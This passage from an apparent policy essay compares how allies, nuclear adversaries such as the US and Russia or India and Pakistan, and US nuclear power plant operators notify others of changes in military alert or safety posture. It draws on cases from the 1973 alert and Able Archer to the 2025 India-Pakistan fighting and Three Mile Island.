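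The allies agreed in 2015 that the transfer would depend on conditions. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (2026) lists three: South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the allies must be able to counter the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation must be suitable. In October 2026 the combined commander, General Xavier Brunson, said that new standards were needed because conditions had changed. Seoul answered that it would keep to the existing agreement. It wanted the transfer to happen in 2028 or earlier, while Brunson had mentioned the first quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul sticks to existing agreement on OPCON transfer* (2026).

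Bahk (2026) reported in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* that the allies had completed an assessment for the second of three verification stages during their August exercise, but had still not set a target year for the OPCON transfer by the end of October. They had also moved the annual defence ministers' meeting, where Seoul hoped to settle the matter, to early 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026) reported that the two ministers would meet in Washington in December instead. The Nuclear Consultative Group was also due to report to the annual meeting.

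### What joint approval leaves out

For the changes it covers, joint approval is a more reliable way to give allies notice than a promise to inform them. An official can forget such a promise or delay keeping it until the ally can no longer object. But a commander who needs both presidents' approval for DEFCON 3 has to ask them first, and the request gives them prior notice. However, one hesitant president can delay the alert, and therefore the transfer of Korean troops to the combined commander.

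Joint approval, however, applies only to the combined command. South Korea can raise its own alert level or deploy special forces at home. The United States can alert forces elsewhere, as it did in October 1973, even though North Korea might respond by threatening the South. Either government can also withdraw units from the command by giving notice, without the other's approval.

Readiness can also fall without a change in DEFCON, because cutting an exercise short reduces the forces' practice. *How Trump's order to scale back drills complicates Seoul's wartime command bid* (Seo, 2026) reports that the August 2026 exercise ended early after President Trump ordered the allies to scale back their drills.

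Neither kind of rule helps much when the people ordering a move are hiding it from their own government. In 2024 the foreign ministry could not have warned Washington of a plan that the minister did not know about. It might help to require the officers who move the troops, as well as ministries, to report directly to the combined command's operations centre. Under such a rule, a duty officer in a helicopter unit might have sent a routine message on the night of the 2024 attempt. But unit commanders were part of the 1979 coup, and the authorities arrested or suspended several senior commanders after the 2024 attempt, so the rule would have worked only if someone lower down had followed it.

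## Notices between nuclear adversaries

Unlike the United States and South Korea, the United States and the Soviet Union had no shared headquarters, and each feared that information about its forces might help the other destroy them. Starting in 1963, they still agreed on ways to tell each other about nuclear accidents, missile launches and exercises. But none of their five main agreements requires either side to report a change in its alert level. A rule in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, came close to requiring this, but it ended with the treaty in 2009. India and Pakistan later made similar agreements with much the same gap.

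### The hotline

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, President Kennedy proposed advance notice of military movements in a disarmament programme in September 1961, and Soviet negotiators added it to their own draft treaty in July 1962. The Soviet Union would not agree to it separately from the rest of its disarmament plan. The Cuban missile crisis then showed how badly the two leaders needed a direct line, and in June 1963 the governments agreed to set one up, but did not agree on advance notice.

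The United States argued against listing the situations in which it and the Soviet Union might use the hotline. An American working paper of December 1962 gave one example, a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but described a full list as neither necessary nor desirable. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, says only that the link is "for use in time of emergency". Each government promised to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum does not specify which events require a message, when it must be sent or what it must contain.

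The first version of the Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup. Two satellite circuits began operating in January 1978, and fax machines, added in 1986, let the leaders send each other maps and charts.

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the American fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. No agreement required this notice of a change in military posture. The two governments used the line again during the war of October 1973, but Washington left Moscow to find out about the worldwide American alert on its own.

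### Accidents and false alarms

The US-Soviet accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 created the first firm duties to notify. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as published by the US State Department, requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The same duty applies if a side's missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, and war could result. Each side must also give advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will leave its national territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

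In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misunderstanding, and "may" inform or question the other. None of this covers a deliberate alert, because the government that orders one knows why, even if its adversary does not.

The rule about warning systems sounds strict, but a government can easily find reasons not to apply it. On 9 November 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on NORAD's live computers and displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Interceptors took off before officers discovered the error. The story reached the press, and within a week the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger. The rule must have been meant to cover this sort of false alarm, in which one side briefly prepares to defend itself against the other. But the United States could have argued, perhaps correctly,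 that the rule did not apply because the system had detected no objects, only a tape, and the alarm was over within minutes. After such an alarm, the side that made the mistake has little wish to report it.

### Scheduled notices and the Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened on 1 April 1988. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian center is in the Ministry of Defence. The US State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes a satellite link very similar to the hotline but separate from it, because the hotline is reserved for heads of government. Each side writes in its own language, and the messages are confidential unless both agree otherwise.

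The Centers mainly send notices that other agreements require. According to the State Department's commentary, they have no crisis management role. But a protocol to the agreement lets either side send other messages as a "display of good will", so a government could use the Centers to explain an alert the same day.

Most traffic through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is routine, which is part of its value. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff contact each other every two hours to test the line, and that they exchange messages about maintenance. They also sometimes send messages that no treaty requires. The American center's officers translate notices from five languages, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. A channel in daily use is less likely to fail in a crisis than the warning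 network of 1958, whose owners argued over whether to allow routine messages on it.

The best-known notices concern missile launches. The 1971 agreement covered only launches towards the other country. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft, but these did not have to identify the hazard. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed that the two sides announce every long-range missile launch. Negotiators wrote this into the draft START treaty, but in May 1988 they made it a separate agreement, a decision that became important in 2026.

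The US State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* covers land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. At least 24 hours before a launch, the sender gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. For a submarine launch, the launch area can be as broad as a quarter of an ocean. The other side's radar crews then know what to expect and roughly where, but not the submarine's exact position. The notice stays valid for four days, and the sender does not have to report a postponement within that period or any cancellation.

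A year later the two governments agreed to notify each other of major exercises. The US Department of Defense's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* requires each side to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers every year, at least 14 days before it begins. The deadline is set in Coordinated Universal Time, which prevents disputes over time zones.

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Channel |
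|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None; either side may use it in an emergency | None | Whatever the sender chooses | Direct link between heads of government |
| Accidents, 1971 | Nuclear incidents and warning-system alarms that could lead to war; launches towards the other side | Immediately; in advance for launches | Not specified | Hotline if urgent; the Centers for launches since 1988 |
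| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Whatever other agreements require; optional goodwill messages | Set by the other agreements | Agreed formats | The Centers' own link |
| Missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | The Centers |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers each year | 14 days before | When the exercise begins | The Centers |

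The United States could move its whole bomber force from DEFCON 5 to DEFCON 2 without having to notify Russia under any of these five agreements. The 1988 and 1989 rules cover events that staffs plan weeks ahead and have no reason to hide, and the 1971 rules cover events that nobody ordered. A government orders an alert intentionally and in a hurry, often to impress the country that would receive the notice. Both governments presumably wanted to remain free to decide how much to explain.

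### The dispersal rule in START I

START I required the two sides to report one kind of raised readiness, called an "operational dispersal". This was a crisis measure in which a country moved its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases so that an enemy could not destroy them all at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications* shows that the country had to notify the other side within 18 hours of the start. The notice gave the date, the time and the reasons. None of the five agreements in the table requires a government to give reasons.

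Eighteen hours is a long time to wait for a notice in a nuclear crisis. NATO's members were indignant in 1973 after waiting seven hours. After eighteen, the other side's satellites would probably have detected the bombers leaving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* says that the treaty's notices were meant to help each side understand what such systems detected. A late explanation can still stop a government from assuming the worst if the government has waited for it.

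The rule had a large exception. Article XIV of the treaty, in the copy published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, allowed a country to suspend most of its other notices and all inspections for as long as its forces were dispersed, with no time limit. Afterwards the country had three days to resume its notices and update the other side's data. The negotiators evidently accepted that no military staff would report the location of its missiles while trying to hide them, and they wrote in an exception so that neither side would have to break the treaty in a crisis. A missile test during a nuclear crisis is the event that the other side is most likely to mistake for an attack, and the treaty did not allow either country to suspend the launch notices agreed in 1988.

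The dispersal rule also did not cover many alerts, because a country could put silo crews on higher readiness, cancel leave and staff its wartime headquarters without dispersing anything. START I expired on 5 December 2009, according to a commentary published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and the rule expired with it. Any similar rule in New START, which replaced START I, would have ended when that treaty expired in February 2026.

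### Able Archer

In November 1983, when only the hotline and the 1971 agreement existed, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which mainly headquarters staff rehearsed how the alliance would request and receive permission to use nuclear weapons. The participants moved through the alert levels on paper and ended with a simulated nuclear strike. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very poor. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals had standing orders to look for preparations for a surprise attack.

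During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response. He did not know then how seriously Moscow might be taking the exercise.

People have argued ever since about how dangerous this was. In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not really believed war was near. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of outside advisers with access to secret files, reviewed the evidence and thought the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. More recently the historian Simon Miles has argued that the scare is largely a myth. Soviet intelligence had followed Able Archer in earlier years and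 knew what it was, and he found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger case about the Politburo, since nobody has produced a document or a top-level witness showing that it really feared an imminent strike. The alert in East Germany and Poland is harder to dismiss. Commanders there took precautions against an exercise, and if Perroots had responded with precautions of his own, they would have been reacting to real measures. That could have happened even if nobody in Moscow had believed at the start that NATO would attack.

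Neither side had to notify the other. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, and a headquarters exercise involves far fewer. Able Archer was not a strategic exercise with heavy bombers and involved no missile launches, so NATO could hold the same exercise today without having to notify Russia under any agreement in the table. In recent years NATO has voluntarily announced its annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, to the public in advance. This probably does more good than a rule requiring 14 days' notice of one bomber exercise a year. There is no comparable practice for the real alert that a nervous commander orders in response to an exercise.

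### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance. The notice reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it to the radar crews.

The crews saw a rocket with several stages climbing fast from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American missile submarines might operate. Their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes his officers worked out that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

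It is uncertain how close this came to disaster. It seems an exaggeration to call it, as many do, the nearest the world has come to nuclear war since 1962. Relations were fairly good, a war would be unlikely to begin with a single missile, and some specialists suspect that Yeltsin's staff played up the briefcase to show a president in command during an unpopular war in Chechnya. But a single missile exploding high above Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger attack, and the warning system did treat the rocket as a possible threat.

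The case is clearer as a test of notification. Norway gave notice as a careful sender should, but the notice failed inside the Russian government, much as emergency messages had stalled in Ottawa in 1958. The diplomatic route may have made this more likely, because a diplomatic notice has to pass from a foreign ministry to the armed forces, while a message to the Russian Risk Reduction Center arrives in the Ministry of Defence. But Norway had no link to the center, and the 1988 agreement did not cover research rockets.

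Moscow arguably should also have notified Washington that morning. The 1971 agreement required Russia to notify the United States immediately if its warning systems detected an unidentified object and war could result. The usual accounts of the incident mention no such message. This is the hardest duty in the agreement for a frightened government to meet. Yeltsin and his officers had only a few minutes, and a government that thinks it may be under attack is unlikely to start by telling the suspected attacker what its radars can see.

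In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to extend launch notices to space launches and research rockets, and to run a joint warning centre in Moscow staffed by officers from both countries. Neither plan came into operation.

### The alert order of February 2022 and the Oreshnik

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin gave a televised order to his defence minister and the chief of the general staff to put Russia's deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". Western analysts did not recognise the phrase as a step on any known Russian scale, so the audience knew that the alert level had changed but not what it had been or what it was now. The next day the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported that the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers had started working with extra staff.

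American officials said they had seen no unusual movements of nuclear forces, and they did not change their own alert level. They also postponed and later cancelled a Minuteman III missile test so that Russia would not misread the launch. This was a sensible response to an unclear signal, but it depended on American satellites. A country without similar satellites would have had to rely on Putin's words alone.

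Putin himself promptly announced the change in alert status, but he meant it as a warning to the West to stay out of the war in Ukraine, and a vague warning is often more frightening than an exact one. A message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers saying that a few dozen more officers were on shift would have been more accurate but less frightening.

Routine notices continued during the same war. In October 2022 Russia told the United States in advance about Grom, its annual nuclear exercise, and the U.S. government confirmed that Russia had met its obligations. The United States and its allies were openly worried at the time that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so without the notice they could have mistaken a large rehearsal of a nuclear strike for the start of a real one.

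On 21 November 2024, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile armed with conventional warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had no duty to warn anyone because the missile was of intermediate range, but that its Risk Reduction Center had sent the United States an automatic notice 30 minutes before launch. The Pentagon confirmed that the United States had received notice shortly before the launch.

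If Peskov was right about the missile's range, the 1988 agreement did not require Russia to give notice. But the Pentagon said the missile was based on the RS-26, an intercontinental missile. If it counted as intercontinental, the agreement applied and the notice was more than 23 hours late. The notice still came early enough for American warning crews to know that the launch was not an attack on the United States, though people in the target area received no notice. Half an hour was also too short for Washington to do much for Ukraine, which was presumably why Russia did not give a full day's notice.

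### What outlived New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty, mostly about the location and condition of missiles and bombers. Russia stopped sending these notices when Putin suspended its participation that February. The United States kept sending its own until June, when it began withholding most of them. Both countries continued to announce their missile launches.

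New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign ministry declared that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under it, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Russia ‘no longer bound’ by nuclear arms limits* (2026). On the same day, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both governments to keep exchanging launch notices, which he described as a practice under New START, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). His advice was good, but the notices were at less risk than he implied, because the 1988 agreement on them has no end date and a party must give a year's written notice before leaving. Negotiators had kept that agreement separate from START, so it could outlast every later treaty. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (May 2026) says that the United States and Russia have continued the notices "to this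 day".

Little else replaced the treaty. Hours after it expired, Washington announced that the two countries would restore the high-level military contacts broken off in 2021, SITA reports in *Washington a Moskva obnovia vojenský dialóg na vysokej úrovni*. But six months later there was no dialogue on arms control, according to a source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that nuclear risks should be reduced, but she mentions no new duty to notify.

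Governments have also begun to disagree about launch notices. In August 2026 the United States, Ukraine and 39 other countries called on all states to announce missile launches in advance, according to the Ukrainian journalist Шульга in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*. They asked for at least a day's notice, the same as in the 1988 agreement, and wanted it for satellite launches too. The Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* that Russia's foreign ministry had dismissed the appeal as unfounded. Russia already notifies Washington of its long-range missile launches, so it may have objected mostly to which countries were asking.

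### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan share a land border, so a missile fired from one can reach the other within minutes. They also have fewer satellites to watch each other. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, near the border. Pakistan could not tell whether it was practice or the start of an invasion, so it moved its own forces forward. For some weeks the two countries seemed close to war.

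India and Pakistan already had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's day-to-day activity. It dates from the 1971 war, and neither side used it well during Brasstacks. In December 1990 the two governments agreed that the directors' offices should talk every week, whether or not they had anything to report, and three more agreements followed.

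The first, of April 1991, covers exercises and troop movements. Each side tells the other in writing about large exercises, 15 days ahead for a division and up to 60 days ahead for anything larger than a corps, and keeps them a set distance from the border. The notice gives the size, area and length of the exercise, and the other side can ask for clarification. Each side should also give two days' notice, where possible, when it moves a division or more into the border region for internal security duties. This goes further than anything between Washington and Moscow, because a real movement of troops triggers it. But it covers only troops sent to deal with riots or insurgents. A government that moves a division towards the border to threaten its neighbour can hardly claim that purpose, and the agreement does not otherwise require it to report the movement.

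An October 2005 agreement covers flight tests of ballistic missiles. The testing country must give at least three days' notice, through the foreign ministries and embassies, of a launch window of up to five days. It must not aim the missile to land close to the border. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly low under their own power all the way to the target.

The third agreement, of February 2007, requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accident with one of its nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. This was also the central idea of the American and Soviet agreement of 1971. Neither pair of countries has an agreement that requires either side to report that it has raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.

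### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile, by most accounts a BrahMos cruise missile, crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it for the whole flight and calculated that it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace.

India did not alert Pakistan on the night of 9 March 2022, when it accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. The Pakistani army described the incident at a press conference on 10 March. On 11 March the Indian defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and called the incident deeply regrettable. In August India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan reasonably complained at the time that India should have told it immediately.

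Yet India may not have broken any of the three agreements. The 2005 rule did not apply because the missile was not ballistic and nobody had planned to test it. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and this BrahMos was not carrying a nuclear warhead, though it probably could have. The text does not clearly support a more generous reading, in which the agreement also applies because a missile flying towards a nuclear-armed neighbour creates a risk of nuclear war whatever it carries.

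India's failure to notify Pakistan of the accidental launch had little to do with law or equipment. The two military operations offices had a hotline, and their staff spoke every week. In a one-minute call, India could have told Pakistan that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming. Perhaps the officers responsible did not understand quickly enough what had happened, or did not want to report it to their superiors. The duty officer in New Delhi can warn Pakistan only if someone tells him about the launch. An agreement that explicitly covered accidental launches of any missile, and gave the base commander's report a direct route to the hotline, would at least prevent officials from claiming that nobody was responsible for calling.

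Pakistan's officers limited the damage by waiting for an explanation. Relations between the two countries were relatively calm at the time, and the officers might not have waited if the incident had happened three years later.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, expelled its military attachés and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. But the military hotline stayed open, and the two countries' operations staffs used it on 29 April to discuss gunfire across the line that divides Kashmir.

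Early on 7 May India struck, without warning, nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it said belonged to militant groups. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said that after the strikes he had tried to explain to his Pakistani counterpart what India had hit and why, but that Pakistan had rejected the approach and answered that a severe response was inevitable.

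Even this message caused trouble at home. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, seemed to say in an interview that India had told Pakistan about the strikes at the start of the operation. The opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, called that a crime and asked how many aircraft India had lost because of it. The foreign ministry said that the message had gone out only after the strikes had begun. If a government tells an enemy too much, its own voters may accuse it of treason, which gives officials a strong reason to send the notice late or not at all.

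The closest thing to news of a nuclear alert came through the press. On 10 May, after attacks on several air bases, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Within hours, the defence minister denied there was any such meeting. Pakistan had no obligation to explain, and India had to judge for itself whether this was a threat, confusion or both.

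At 3.35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations called General Ghai, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Diplomats from the United States and other countries had spent the previous day pressing both governments, and India and the United States still disagree about how much that pressure mattered. The hotline had not prevented the fighting, but once both sides were ready to stop, it let two officers who could give the order speak directly and set a time.

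### Why some notices survive

Both pairs of countries generally kept sending notices of planned launches and exercises, and testing the lines that carried them, through the worst periods. But notices of alerts, attacks and embarrassing accidents came late, came through the media or did not come at all. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the ceasefire, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th year in a row, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them.

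The yearly exchange of lists is easier to sustain partly because the governments have already agreed to it. The agreement sets the date, so officials exchange the lists every New Year's Day unless a minister orders them to stop and defends that order. A notice about an alert requires a minister to decide, during a crisis, to do something that benefits an adversary.

Even routine notices can stop suddenly. Thousands of messages about missiles and bombers were routine under New START, but Russia stopped sending them in a day. They helped the recipient check that the treaty was working, which made them useful to withhold in a dispute. Both governments kept the notices that also protect the sender, such as those of missile tests. If Russia hid a test, American officers might mistake it for an attack, and Russia would suffer from the mistake as much as the United States.

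Governments may send notices even when the agreement that provides for them is suspended. In August 2025, India was still refusing to exchange river data under the suspended Indus treaty. But when heavy rain threatened to flood the Tawi river, India warned Pakistan through its embassy in Islamabad and described the message as a humanitarian gesture.

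## How a nuclear power plant tells the government that safety has changed

Companies that run nuclear power plants in the United States must report within minutes or hours when a plant becomes less safe, and they need permission before they weaken certain safeguards. Neither Washington nor Moscow ever fully accepted such a duty for its nuclear forces. The companies' reports go to state and local officials, who may have to evacuate nearby residents, and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. Many of these rules date from the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the operators took three hours to call anyone in government.

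### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A misleading light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

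| Time | Since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | – | The pumps stop and the reactor shuts down |
| 6:22 | 2 h 22 min | Operators close a second valve, which stops the leak |
| About 6:55 | 2 h 55 min | After radiation alarms, the plant declares a site emergency |
| 7:02 | 3 h 2 min | The plant calls Pennsylvania's emergency management agency |
| Soon after 7:00 | Just over 3 h | The plant calls the NRC's regional office and reaches an answering service |
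| 7:24 | 3 h 24 min | The plant declares a general emergency |
| 7:45 | 3 h 45 min | The NRC's regional office opens and gets the message |
| 7:50 | 3 h 50 min | The state's emergency director tells Governor Dick Thornburgh |
| 8:00 | 4 h | NRC headquarters learns of the accident |
| 8:25 | 4 h 25 min | A Harrisburg radio station broadcasts the news |
| 9:15 | 5 h 15 min | The NRC tells the White House |

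Staff at Three Mile Island called the state within about ten minutes of declaring an emergency. Nearly all the delay came before the declaration, when operators misread their instruments and did not recognise the accident while the core was overheating. About half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then lost another 40 minutes because its duty officer was on his way to work. Harrisburg's mayor learned of the accident from a Boston radio station that called to ask how he was responding.

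Two days later, NRC staff in Washington misinterpreted a correct radiation reading. A helicopter crew had measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's vents, but nobody told Washington where the crew had taken the measurement. The staff had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, so they assumed the reading came from there and recommended an evacuation. Thornburgh hesitated, and later that day advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

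The NRC began formally reconsidering emergency planning in June 1979. By 1980, each plant had a dedicated telephone line to the agency's operations center, where a duty officer was available 24 hours a day, according to the NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*.

### Four emergency classes

American plants now use a common scale of four emergency classes.

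| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be deteriorating, or there is a security threat; nobody expects a release that needs a response outside the plant |
| Alert | A substantial loss of safety has happened or may happen; any release should be small |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will; dangerous doses should not reach beyond the site boundary |
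| General emergency | Serious core damage has begun or is imminent, and the containment may fail; dangerous doses may reach people outside |

Each plant has a list of the instrument readings and events that correspond to each emergency class. The operator agrees the list with state and local governments, and the NRC approves it. The shift manager therefore has to check readings and events against the list, and relies much less on personal judgement about whether the situation is serious enough to notify the government.

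Appendix E of the NRC's reactor regulations sets the first two deadlines. Operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after signs of it are available in the control room, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. They may not use the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency.

Rule 50.72, reproduced in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires the operator to notify the NRC immediately after notifying state and local authorities, and no later than an hour after the declaration. An operator that uses all the time allowed notifies the state 30 minutes after the first signs and the NRC after 75 minutes. The operator notifies state and local officials first because they decide whether people should evacuate or stay indoors.

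When the notification period starts matters more than how many minutes it lasts. Under the 1957 alerts agreement, a government had to notify its allies only after it had reached its own conclusion about the evidence. At a power plant, the period starts when the signs are available, even if the staff have not yet understood them. This rule directly addresses what went wrong at Three Mile Island, though an operator who misreads the instruments will still miss the deadline.

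The first message to the state is a short one giving the emergency class, whether radioactive material is escaping, which areas it may affect and whether people there need protection. Later messages add the wind, estimated doses and how the accident is likely to develop. The first report to the NRC must also identify the class. If the class is alert or higher, the operator must switch on an automatic data link from the plant's computers to the NRC within an hour.

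After that, the operator must immediately report any worsening of plant conditions, any change of emergency class and the end of the emergency. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", which is sensible because people tend to delay reporting a problem until they understand it. If the NRC asks, the operator must keep a line open to it.

When the dedicated line fails, the operator must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that works. Staff test their lines to the NRC and the local authorities every month, and each plant holds a full exercise with the authorities every two years.

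### Reports when there is no emergency

Many changes in a plant's safety posture fall short of an emergency. For these, 50.72 sets notification deadlines of one, four and eight hours. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events.

| Event | Deadline for telling the NRC |
|---|---|
| The operator departs from its licence conditions to deal with an emergency | 1 hour |
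| The plant starts a shutdown that its licence requires | 4 hours |
| The protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly | 4 hours |
| The company plans a news release, or tells another agency, about an event affecting health, safety or the environment | 4 hours |
| The plant or its main safety barriers are seriously degraded | 8 hours |
| A fault could have prevented an essential safety function | 8 hours |
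| The plant loses much of its ability to monitor an accident or communicate with the outside | 8 hours |

The rule on news releases makes it less likely that the NRC will learn of an event from the radio, as Edward Heath learned of the American alert in 1973. But it doesn't ensure that the public hears promptly. In November 2022 the owner of the Monticello plant in Minnesota told the state and the NRC about a leak of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The NRC posted the notice online, but the company made no public announcement until the following March, and many residents were angry.

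A plant doesn't have to call the NRC every time it takes a backup pump out of service. Its licence normally allows it to run without the pump for a limited period, often 72 hours. If the pump is still out of service after that, the plant must shut down, and it calls the NRC when the shutdown begins. According to the eCFR, the operator also doesn't have to report the failure of a single component under the safety-function rule if a duplicate in the same system was working. This keeps the number of calls manageable, but a plant can have less protection than usual for days without a telephone report to NRC headquarters. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant, may well know.

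### Changing a safeguard

For planned changes, the NRC's rules separate those an operator may make and report later from those that need consent.

Rule 50.59 covers changes to the plant and its procedures, as well as tests and experiments. The operator compares each proposal with the safety analysis behind its licence. It needs the NRC's approval if the change would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits written into the licence) or meet any of eight criteria. Four of these cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure. Two cover changes that could lead to a new type of accident or to a failure with a different result. The last two concern the limits that protect the barriers around the fuel and the methods used in the safety analysis. If no approval is needed, the operator goes ahead, keeps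 a record and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Rule 50.54(q) applies a simpler test to emergency plans. An operator may change its plan without approval if its own analysis shows that the plan will remain as effective, but it must report the change within 30 days of putting it into effect. A change that would reduce the operator's ability to carry out any part of its emergency response needs approval first. For example, a plant that wants to give emergency staff 90 minutes to arrive instead of 60 would normally need approval.

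Both rules require an operator to get consent mainly for reducing protection, and leave it much freer to add protection. This seems right for a dangerous plant, because a delay in approving a weaker safeguard leaves the stronger one in place. A delay in approving a military alert, however, could leave forces unprepared.

The weakness of both rules is that the operator decides whether its own change needs approval. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and concluded that most of the design changes did not need the NRC's approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant for good the next year. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing weaknesses in the company's assessment. A full review would have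 made the NRC look at the design before the company installed the generators, though it might not have caught the fault, which lay partly in the manufacturer's calculations of steam flow.

### Breaking the licence in an emergency

Following a licence condition can be dangerous in an unforeseen accident. Rule 50.54(x) therefore allows a licensee to depart from its licence if the public needs protection immediately and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. A senior operator licensed by the NRC must approve the step beforehand. The licensee must then tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour, unless it has already reported the event by declaring an emergency class.

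This exception is much narrower than the one in START I, which let a country stop most of its notices while its forces were dispersed. A plant may temporarily set aside a licence condition, but its duty to report becomes stricter, with the shortest deadline for any event outside the four emergency classes. The NRC gets no chance to object first, because the crew may have only minutes to act and officials in Washington know less about the plant.

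### The revision under way since 2025

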